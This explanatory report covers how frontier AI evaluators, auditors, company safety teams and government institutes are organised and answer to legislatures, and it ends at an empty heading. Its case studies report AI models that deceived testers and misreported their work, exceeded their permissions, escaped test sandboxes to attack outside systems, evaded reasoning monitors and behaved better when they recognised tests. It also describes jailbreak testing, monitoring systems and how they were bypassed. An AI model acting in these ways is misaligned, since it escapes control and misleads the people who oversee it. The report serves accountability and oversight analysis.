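# How frontier AI evaluators, auditors and safety teams are organised, and how they answer to legislatures

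## What AI evaluation bodies do and what it means to answer to a legislature

AI evaluation bodies test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time, and report on what those models can do, how they tend to behave and how well their safeguards hold. Some of these bodies are teams inside the companies that build the models; others are government institutes, small nonprofits or commercial firms. Only a few companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

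The British and American governments each set up a testing institute in 2023. Neither can order a company to do anything, and legislators have begun to ask what the testing achieves. In August 2026 Congress wanted to know why the American institute had stopped publishing its results, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). In November a House of Commons committee called for a new regulator with power to pause high-risk training and block releases, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

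### Tests, audits and the documents around them

An evaluation is a test of a model, much as a crash test is a test of a car. The US road safety agency runs cars with dummies in them into walls, shares the measurements and uses them to set national standards. AI evaluators mostly take measurements without setting standards. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), testers time how long they need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, although the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. AISI leaves others to judge whether several hours is long enough. In 2024 the institute insisted that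 it would neither certify any system as safe nor take responsibility for a release, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

An audit begins with somebody else's claim, or with a standard, and checks whether the facts match, much as an outside accountant checks a company's books. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the AI version as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, on the basis of deep access to non-public information. The subject is the whole company. An evaluator might establish that a model refuses to help with a nerve agent; an auditor would also want to know who can copy the model, whether staff use a less guarded version internally, and who approved the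 release. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out material deception. Current practice peaks at the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible, so an "audit" of an AI company in 2026 carries much less assurance than the word suggests. (Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, and so have a stake in the idea.)

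A system card is a document that a developer writes about a new model and publishes with it. In the card for its Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic listed its training data: public web pages up to March 2025, material from third parties and paid contractors, and data from users who had opted in. Cards also give test results, sometimes from outside testers.

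A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the danger its models pose, and it is not triggered by any single release. Anthropic publishes such reports. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed what Anthropic wrote in February 2026 about the risks of AI systems automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) argues that Anthropic's reasoning did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey about model use that METR thought provided little evidence, given its sample size and wording.

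The safety case is the most demanding of these documents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where it will be used. A fairground operator makes a small safety case when they use load tests and inspection records to argue that a ride is safe at a certain speed for anyone over a certain height. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers are supposed to maintain the case from the start of development until they decommission the system.

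Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case for an AI model might look like. Its objective requires the developer to show that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could cause such an event only if it had certain abilities, that experts have drawn a red line for each ability, and that the model falls short of every line. Test results are the evidence. The scope limits the claim to stated conditions, such as access through a monitored online service and no more than a year's expected improvement in the tools around the model. Beyond those conditions, the developer has to write a new case. The developer bears the burden of proof throughout, since reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Critics reply that a safety case can create false confidence,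 because an adequate one is hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

The same result can be used in all of these. Suppose a model fails, in an evaluation, to help novices grow a virus in a laboratory. The system card reports that result as a score, the risk report gives it as one reason for thinking the danger is low, and a safety case uses it to support a specific claim. An auditor would check that the test happened as described.

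### One model, from training to release

The developer's safety team has the earliest and fullest access to a new model, and British law gives no outsider a right to examine it. The team tests the model against the company's safety framework, a plan covering all of the company's frontier systems. The framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

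Government institutes may test models before release, by agreement with the developer. CAISI, the American institute, which has since become CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Britain's AISI has similar arrangements. According to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Such access depends on the company and, it seems, on the company's government.

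An outside evaluator may test the model in the same weeks or examine the developer's reasoning. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR nearly the same access as an employee. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

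After an evaluation, the company usually decides what to do about the results. The Commons committee heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The US government did intervene in 2026, imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI, the government's own testing institute, as peripheral to those decisions. The system cards for these models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This difference is at most suggestive, because CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings and a developer might well leave such findings out of a public card.

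Auditors do not work at one fixed stage. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep reviews of a company's governance, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring in between. Each finding would lapse once its assumptions failed. At the White House, company leaders voluntarily committed to independent external audits, as TechRadar noted in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

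### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) argues for a strict definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* gives much the same sequence of account, debate and consequences as the usual breakdown of the idea. All these bodies publish something, but publishing alone does not make them accountable in this sense.

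The definition excludes openness alone, because publishing a document does not expose anyone to questions from a particular forum. It also excludes consultation, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include consequences, and some would settle for reporting and debate. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from providing information voluntarily. The sanction may be informal, such as bad publicity or a minister's resignation.

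Applied to a body that tests AI models, or to the people who direct it, the definition yields six questions:

1. Who has to give the account, and to which forum?
2. Does a law or a settled rule oblige them to give it, or do they volunteer?
3. Does the account cover the body's own conduct (which models it tested, what it told the developer, what changed as a result), or only its findings about models?
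4. Can the forum ask questions and see the evidence behind the answers?
5. Does the forum reach a judgement?
6. What can happen to the body, or to those in charge of it, afterwards?

A system card fails the first question because it has readers but no forum. METR's review of the February risk report does better, because METR examined the reasoning and delivered a judgement, and Anthropic risked embarrassment. Bovens allows for obligations that an actor takes on voluntarily, so the review may qualify as accountability, but the forum is an unelected private nonprofit.

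A government institute usually answers to the legislature through ministers. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to officials, and each group explains its actions to the one that delegated to it. On 8 July 2026, the Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) session on AI heard from three ministers, including the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. No AISI scientist sat on that panel. Bovens calls this the hierarchical strategy, in which the person at the top answers for everyone below. A committee then doesn't have to work out which official did what, but it hears about technical work from someone who did not do it.

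### What a legislature can use

A legislature's strongest tool is the founding statute, which can set out what a body must do, what it may demand from companies and what it must disclose. Without one, the executive can reshape the body alone. President Biden created the American institute by executive order in 2023, and the Commerce Secretary renamed it in June 2025, as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. It was renamed again in 2026. The British minister Peter Kyle likewise changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name at a conference in Munich in February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

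A legislature can also exert control by attaching conditions to the money it grants. The American CAISI receives $10 million a year. AISI's budget is about eight times as large according to the Associated Press, and almost six times as large according to Transformer.

A legislature can also require by law that reports be published at fixed intervals. This is a stronger check than asking questions afterwards, and it matters most when the news is unwelcome. According to Transformer, in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Congress was asking about it by August.

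Committees can summon witnesses and hold hearings. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons' other committees. He told it that AI could outpace human oversight and announced a new Cabinet committee on the subject, IBTimes UK reported in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) treats oversight in the United States as a series of actions that serve as both symbols and signals, and suggests that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. Counting hearings is therefore a poor way to measure how closely legislators oversee the executive.

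Audit offices, such as Britain's National Audit Office, can examine whether a public body spends money lawfully and well. They can expose waste and recommend changes, but they usually depend on parliament to put pressure on the minister. Confidential briefings cover material too dangerous to publish, such as details of how a model helped with a pathogen. Members who attend cannot repeat what they learn to the people they represent.

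No legislature has time to use all of this on every agency. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished "police patrol" from "fire alarm" oversight, and political scientists still use the distinction. In police patrol oversight, legislators look for trouble themselves, for example by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In fire alarm oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch an agency and complain when something goes wrong. Patrols use a lot of resources, and much of what legislators inspect turns out to be in order. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that a Congress that waits for alarms has not necessarily abandoned its job.

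The argument for alarms assumes that people outside can detect a problem. In frontier AI, much of the evidence is inside the companies, so the alarm depends on staff, outside evaluators and incident reports. The Commons committee found that Britain has no mandatory reporting of incidents or near misses and too little protection for whistleblowers. Former employees described to it the contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can keep people quiet. Patrols also have a weakness, because every member of a legislature benefits from an inspection but would rather leave the work to a colleague.

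### The main bodies

Of the public bodies below, only the European Commission's AI Office has statutory powers over developers. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

| Body | Who founded it | Who pays | Legal powers over developers | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer safety teams | The AI companies | The company | None; authority is internal | Company executives and board |
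| AISI (UK) | British government, 2023 | British taxpayers | None; access is voluntary | Ministers, who answer to Parliament |
| CAISSI (US) | President Biden, by executive order, 2023 | US taxpayers | None; access is voluntary | Commerce Department and, informally, a White House office |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission, 2024 | EU budget | Can demand information and access to models; the Commission can impose fines | European Commission, which answers to the European Parliament |
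| METR | Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher | Chiefly donors | None; access is by agreement | Its own board; it publishes findings |
| Private auditors | Firms and nonprofits | Usually the company under audit | None of their own | The client's board and, in some cases, a regulator |

People who agree on the facts in that table still disagree about which arrangement deserves trust. Those who would leave assessment to developers point out that a company knows its own model best and can fix a fault before anyone else hears of it. Supporters of a government institute without compulsory powers expect companies to show a scientific partner things they would hide from an enforcer. Some in Washington argue that testers would have more prominence, and perhaps more money, close to the President than in the Commerce Department. Supporters of outside evaluators admitted by agreement say they can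 start work now, with deep access, while legislatures are still drafting laws. Advocates of audits required by law object that such agreements let the company pick its own examiner. The Commons committee holds that ministers answerable to Parliament should decide what risks society accepts, AISI should supply the evidence, and a separate regulator should enforce the decisions.

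## The case for developers assessing their own models

Defenders of self-assessment point first to the developer's early access, which lets its staff test a model during training. The engineers who made the model know what they trained it to do and which unwanted behaviours it developed along the way. They can inspect its internal activity, rerun a test overnight and retrain the model to remove a fault, whereas an outsider could only report the fault. They can also stop a training run that goes wrong, while a government institute would have to ask the company to do so.

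OpenAI's monitoring of its own research depends heavily on this kind of access, and an outside body would struggle to run such a system, though it could inspect one. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

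Developers also have a commercial reason to assess their models accurately. Customers give AI agents access to their code, files and passwords, and are unlikely to keep doing so if the agents exceed their instructions.

### Who tests, who advises and who decides

OpenAI gives evaluation, advice and final decisions to different groups. In December 2023, its first safety framework assigned evaluations and risk forecasting to a Preparedness team, which was to report to a new Safety Advisory Group of people from across the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the committee could also delay a major release until the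 company had resolved safety concerns.

Both bodies still existed on 18 November 2026, when OpenAI described them in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which leaves open how many are.

The committee has become more independent since its creation. In May 2024 its members included OpenAI's new chief scientist and its head of security (Carrier Management, 2024), so people who ran the work were also overseeing it. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, now belongs to the foundation's board. The foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the American government's testing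 institute. He still advises the institute, but will stay out of all model evaluations and anything else involving OpenAI. The foundation and the business still share a chair, Bret Taylor.

Anthropic works from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in 2023. Under the 2025 version, staff tested a model and wrote up its capabilities. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. The chief executive and the officer reported their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust to elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees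 cannot veto a release, so their influence depends on the directors they choose. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

Google DeepMind tests its models against thresholds it calls "critical capability levels", and internal councils of senior staff review the response when a model reaches one. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sits above these councils. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, senior executives made the final decision on the advice of internal and external researchers. In August 2025, xAI (since renamed) assigned each major risk to a designated employee. None of these three companies has put a charity or an independent trust above its board.

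### GPT-6 Astra, from test result to release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 shows the whole sequence in unusual detail. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development, even if the company never intends to release the model.

In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems. It also counts as Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

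On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had reached that view the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI tightened its controls because of this uncertainty and continued testing to resolve it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes the further testing. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so its staff built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a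 hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it got from an ordinary user's account to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

The safeguards had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra acting without authority. OpenAI trained the model to refuse misuse more reliably, and it refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. To address unauthorised action, OpenAI added monitoring that could stop the model and tested Astra's conduct with "honeypots", which are tempting targets planted near a very hard task. Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued the planted targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI decided that the safeguards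 "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and launched the model two days later, but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

A refusal rate of 91.5% means that about one jailbreak attempt in twelve got past the model's own defences. OpenAI relies on further layers, such as automated classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts, to catch the rest. Its framework sets a fairly precise threshold for danger but gives no figure for how much risk may remain, so the people who want to release the model judge whether it is safe enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch had criticised the 2025 text on this point, arguing that without a stated level of assurance the framework was not much of a commitment.

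Other evidence complicates the honeypot result. OpenAI disclosed at launch that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least when testers told them to try. Transformer pointed out that Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Britain's AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target through software the target depends on. OpenAI and AISI tested in different environments, so both results can be correct, but anyone who read only OpenAI's would have concluded that the new model was better behaved in every respect.

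### When the company stopped

The best evidence for self-assessment is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October 2026 that was supposed to handle complex tasks with less human help. In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it went beyond the work it had permission to do without checking back. OpenAI shelved the release on 28 September, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain said the problem reflected a trade-off, because OpenAI had wanted a model that would not give up on difficult tasks, and a more persistent model is harder to keep within its limits.

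No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and it announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time for a flagship product to be missing. It was still holding the model back in mid-November. A company that treated its internal tests as a formality would probably have released the model.

OpenAI also paused training twice. The first pause came after OpenAI agents that had escaped from a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Together with the doubts about Astra's capabilities, this led to a delay that Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described as possibly the first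 public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

The second pause began after 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of its own agents attack its defences. The agents broke out of their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Engineers fixed the weaknesses, and training resumed on 1 October.

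These pauses delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, and they show that a developer can act faster than any existing regulator. But they came after things had already gone wrong, and the details give less support to the idea that a developer sees trouble first and can stop it at once. On 20 September the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint. (The 30-minute rule covers only alerts of the highest priority, and this may not have been one.) Being closest to the model also helps only if someone is monitoring it, and OpenAI later admitted that in July its monitoring had not covered every run in which models could use tools. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the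 company has said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it began.

Outsiders kept finding problems that OpenAI had missed. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

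### Promises that a company can rewrite

A company can change a framework it wrote, and the most prominent example comes from Anthropic. In an earlier edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found that leading developers' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fell short. Anthropic made the plainest commitment, promising not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

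Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead offered more disclosure, through published safety roadmaps and the periodic risk reports that METR has since reviewed.

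Anthropic's defence was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because its rivals would carry on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that had stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The argument is coherent, and OpenAI had already adopted a similar provision. Its 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and keeps its own protections stronger. But Anthropic's argument also concedes a good deal to the critics. If a threshold leads to a pause only when competitors are far enough behind, what happens after a bad test result depends partly on competitors' progress, which no safety team controls.

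Developers' freedom to rewrite their own rules also lets them make those rules stricter. On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, given how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. A legislature would have needed far longer than seven weeks to impose these requirements, but a later chief executive would have found a law harder to undo than company policy.

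The teams, like the policies, are not permanent. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI said its Preparedness staff would draw on the expertise of several groups, including the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI to its intended objectives. OpenAI disbanded that team five months later, less than a year after creating it. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company that month, and some of the staff moved to other groups. OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage is the lead author of the auditing proposal described earlier. OpenAI dissolved a third group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026.

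The company described that last change as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving business, and it may well have been. Safety researchers can sometimes do more inside the teams that train models than in a separate department, and the staff who blocked GPT-6.1 Astra clearly had some authority. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the change was sensible or reduced the safety researchers' influence.

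The companies also disagree about what counts as too dangerous. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity describes what a model can do to well-defended systems. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model that only matched tools already available might pass. xAI used numerical cut-offs, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about weapons and lying less than half the time on a test of honesty. The same model could therefore be acceptable at one company and blocked at another. Developers reply that the science is young and nobody yet knows the right thresholds. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on one common measure, a shared rating system for jailbreaks.

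### Whom the safety teams answer to

OpenAI's internal arrangements fit Bovens's definition of accountability fairly well. The testers report to the advisory group, the executives answer to a board committee, and the committee can ask questions, see the evidence and delay a release. Anthropic's directors, whom the trust helps to choose, can dismiss the chief executive. These forums can impose real sanctions, and their members probably know more about AI than most legislators do.

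These internal bodies meet in private, however. *Path to Astra* does not report what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board committee reviewed the decision, so an outsider cannot learn from it whether the executives accepted the advice or whether anyone dissented. Companies do publish system cards, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on who is responsible for managing risk and on reporting serious incidents externally. Readers can learn from this who should have made a decision, but they have no way to ask why it was made.

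Some outsiders can question a developer's staff by invitation. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 that let four assessors, including METR, talk with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. OpenAI chose the assessors and decides what they can see.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the only outside forum that has put OpenAI under legal obligation. Because OpenAI began as a charity, it needed them not to object when it restructured in 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for a year and a half and obtained concessions, including that OpenAI would prioritise safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions across the two states.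 The campaign considers the most important to be a requirement that the new corporation's directors base safety and security decisions only on OpenAI's mission, not on shareholders' financial interests. No comparable agreement binds Google, Meta or xAI.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it broke its own internal policies, tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them. The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so a similar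 case against another developer would not depend on that developer having been a charity.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and promised to keep working with the attorney general. If the case proceeds, OpenAI may have to explain its safety decisions under oath to a judge who can order the company to change them.

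## The case for a government testing institute without powers of compulsion

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot make anyone answer under oath, and no developer has to give it access to a model. Its defenders regard this as a strength, and the leading companies cooperated for most of AISI's first three years. In September 2026 it lost some of its access for several weeks, for reasons largely outside its control.

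### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Sunak recalls that the pace of development surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). His government set up a taskforce on frontier AI that year under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that a permanent institute would take over the work. Hogarth, who still chairs the institute, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining.

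The summit also produced the agreement behind AISI's access. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative at the summit, explained it to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Nine prominent developers agreed with the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia to let governments help test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford gave two reasons for not leaving the testing to the companies. The first was that private firms do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them. The second was that OpenAI could spend six months testing GPT-4 only because it had no serious competitor then, whereas by late 2023 every month of testing would delay a product's release to paying customers.

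Clifford told the same hearing that unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. Fifteen months later Peter Kyle, the science secretary, renamed the institute and dropped bias from the subjects it covered. Ten days after announcing the change, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He had also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their makers released them openly.

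Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up the science department, which had housed AISI since its foundation. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, and created an AI Taskforce to run the government's overall strategy. The move brought AISI closer to the centre of power, but Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

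The AI Security Institute said in mid-2026 that its funding was £66 million a year and that it had priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The October budget added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. More than 100 technical staff study how far models can help with cyberattacks, how well safeguards hold, whether models behave as their makers intend, and how people could control models that misbehave. Others work on AI that acts or copies itself without permission, and on AI's influence over people's opinions. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies.

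AISI changed its director, its department and its chief technology officer within about five months in 2026. In May the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Henry de Zoete was director by September, and by the end of November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

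### How AISI tests a model

A test begins with the developer's consent. Clifford told MPs that governments should at least be able to use a model in every way the public will. If the company plans to offer a chatbot, government testers need access to the chatbot. If it plans to publish the whole model, they need the whole model, and if customers will be able to retrain it on their own data, the testers must be able to do so too. AISI's early agreements also gave it "logging-free access", which meant that the testers' inputs would not go into later versions of the model. A government testing for biological weapons risks would want to keep its questions out of a commercial product.

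AISI is better placed to judge a finished model than the process that produced it. It says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how leading models are trained and created. Perhaps companies discuss their methods in general terms and withhold the details.

The company sets the release date, so it in effect decides how much time AISI has for testing. Some work can be done quickly. In spring 2026, AISI's red team, the staff who attack a model as a hostile user would, needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice.

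The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows what it can do with early access. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data, and simulations of longer attacks. The model had improved on the challenges and improved significantly on the simulations.

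One of the simulations, called "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. AISI limited the test to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more computing might get further than the model did in the test. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

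AISI shares its findings with three audiences, in different amounts of detail. It tells the developer about the weaknesses it finds, and the developer tries to fix them and reports back. Ministers and the security agencies receive advice, and AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It publishes the rest for the public in blog posts, papers and practical guidance, such as the advice on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI that it published with the National Cyber Security Centre.

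A letter of November 2026 gives an unusual view of what ministers hear from AISI. It told Burnham that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham based his warning to the Liaison Committee about human oversight on this letter, in which AISI stressed how uncertain the judgement was. He was not obliged to make the letter public, but he asked AISI to publish it, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* explains.

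### The Frontier AI Trends Report

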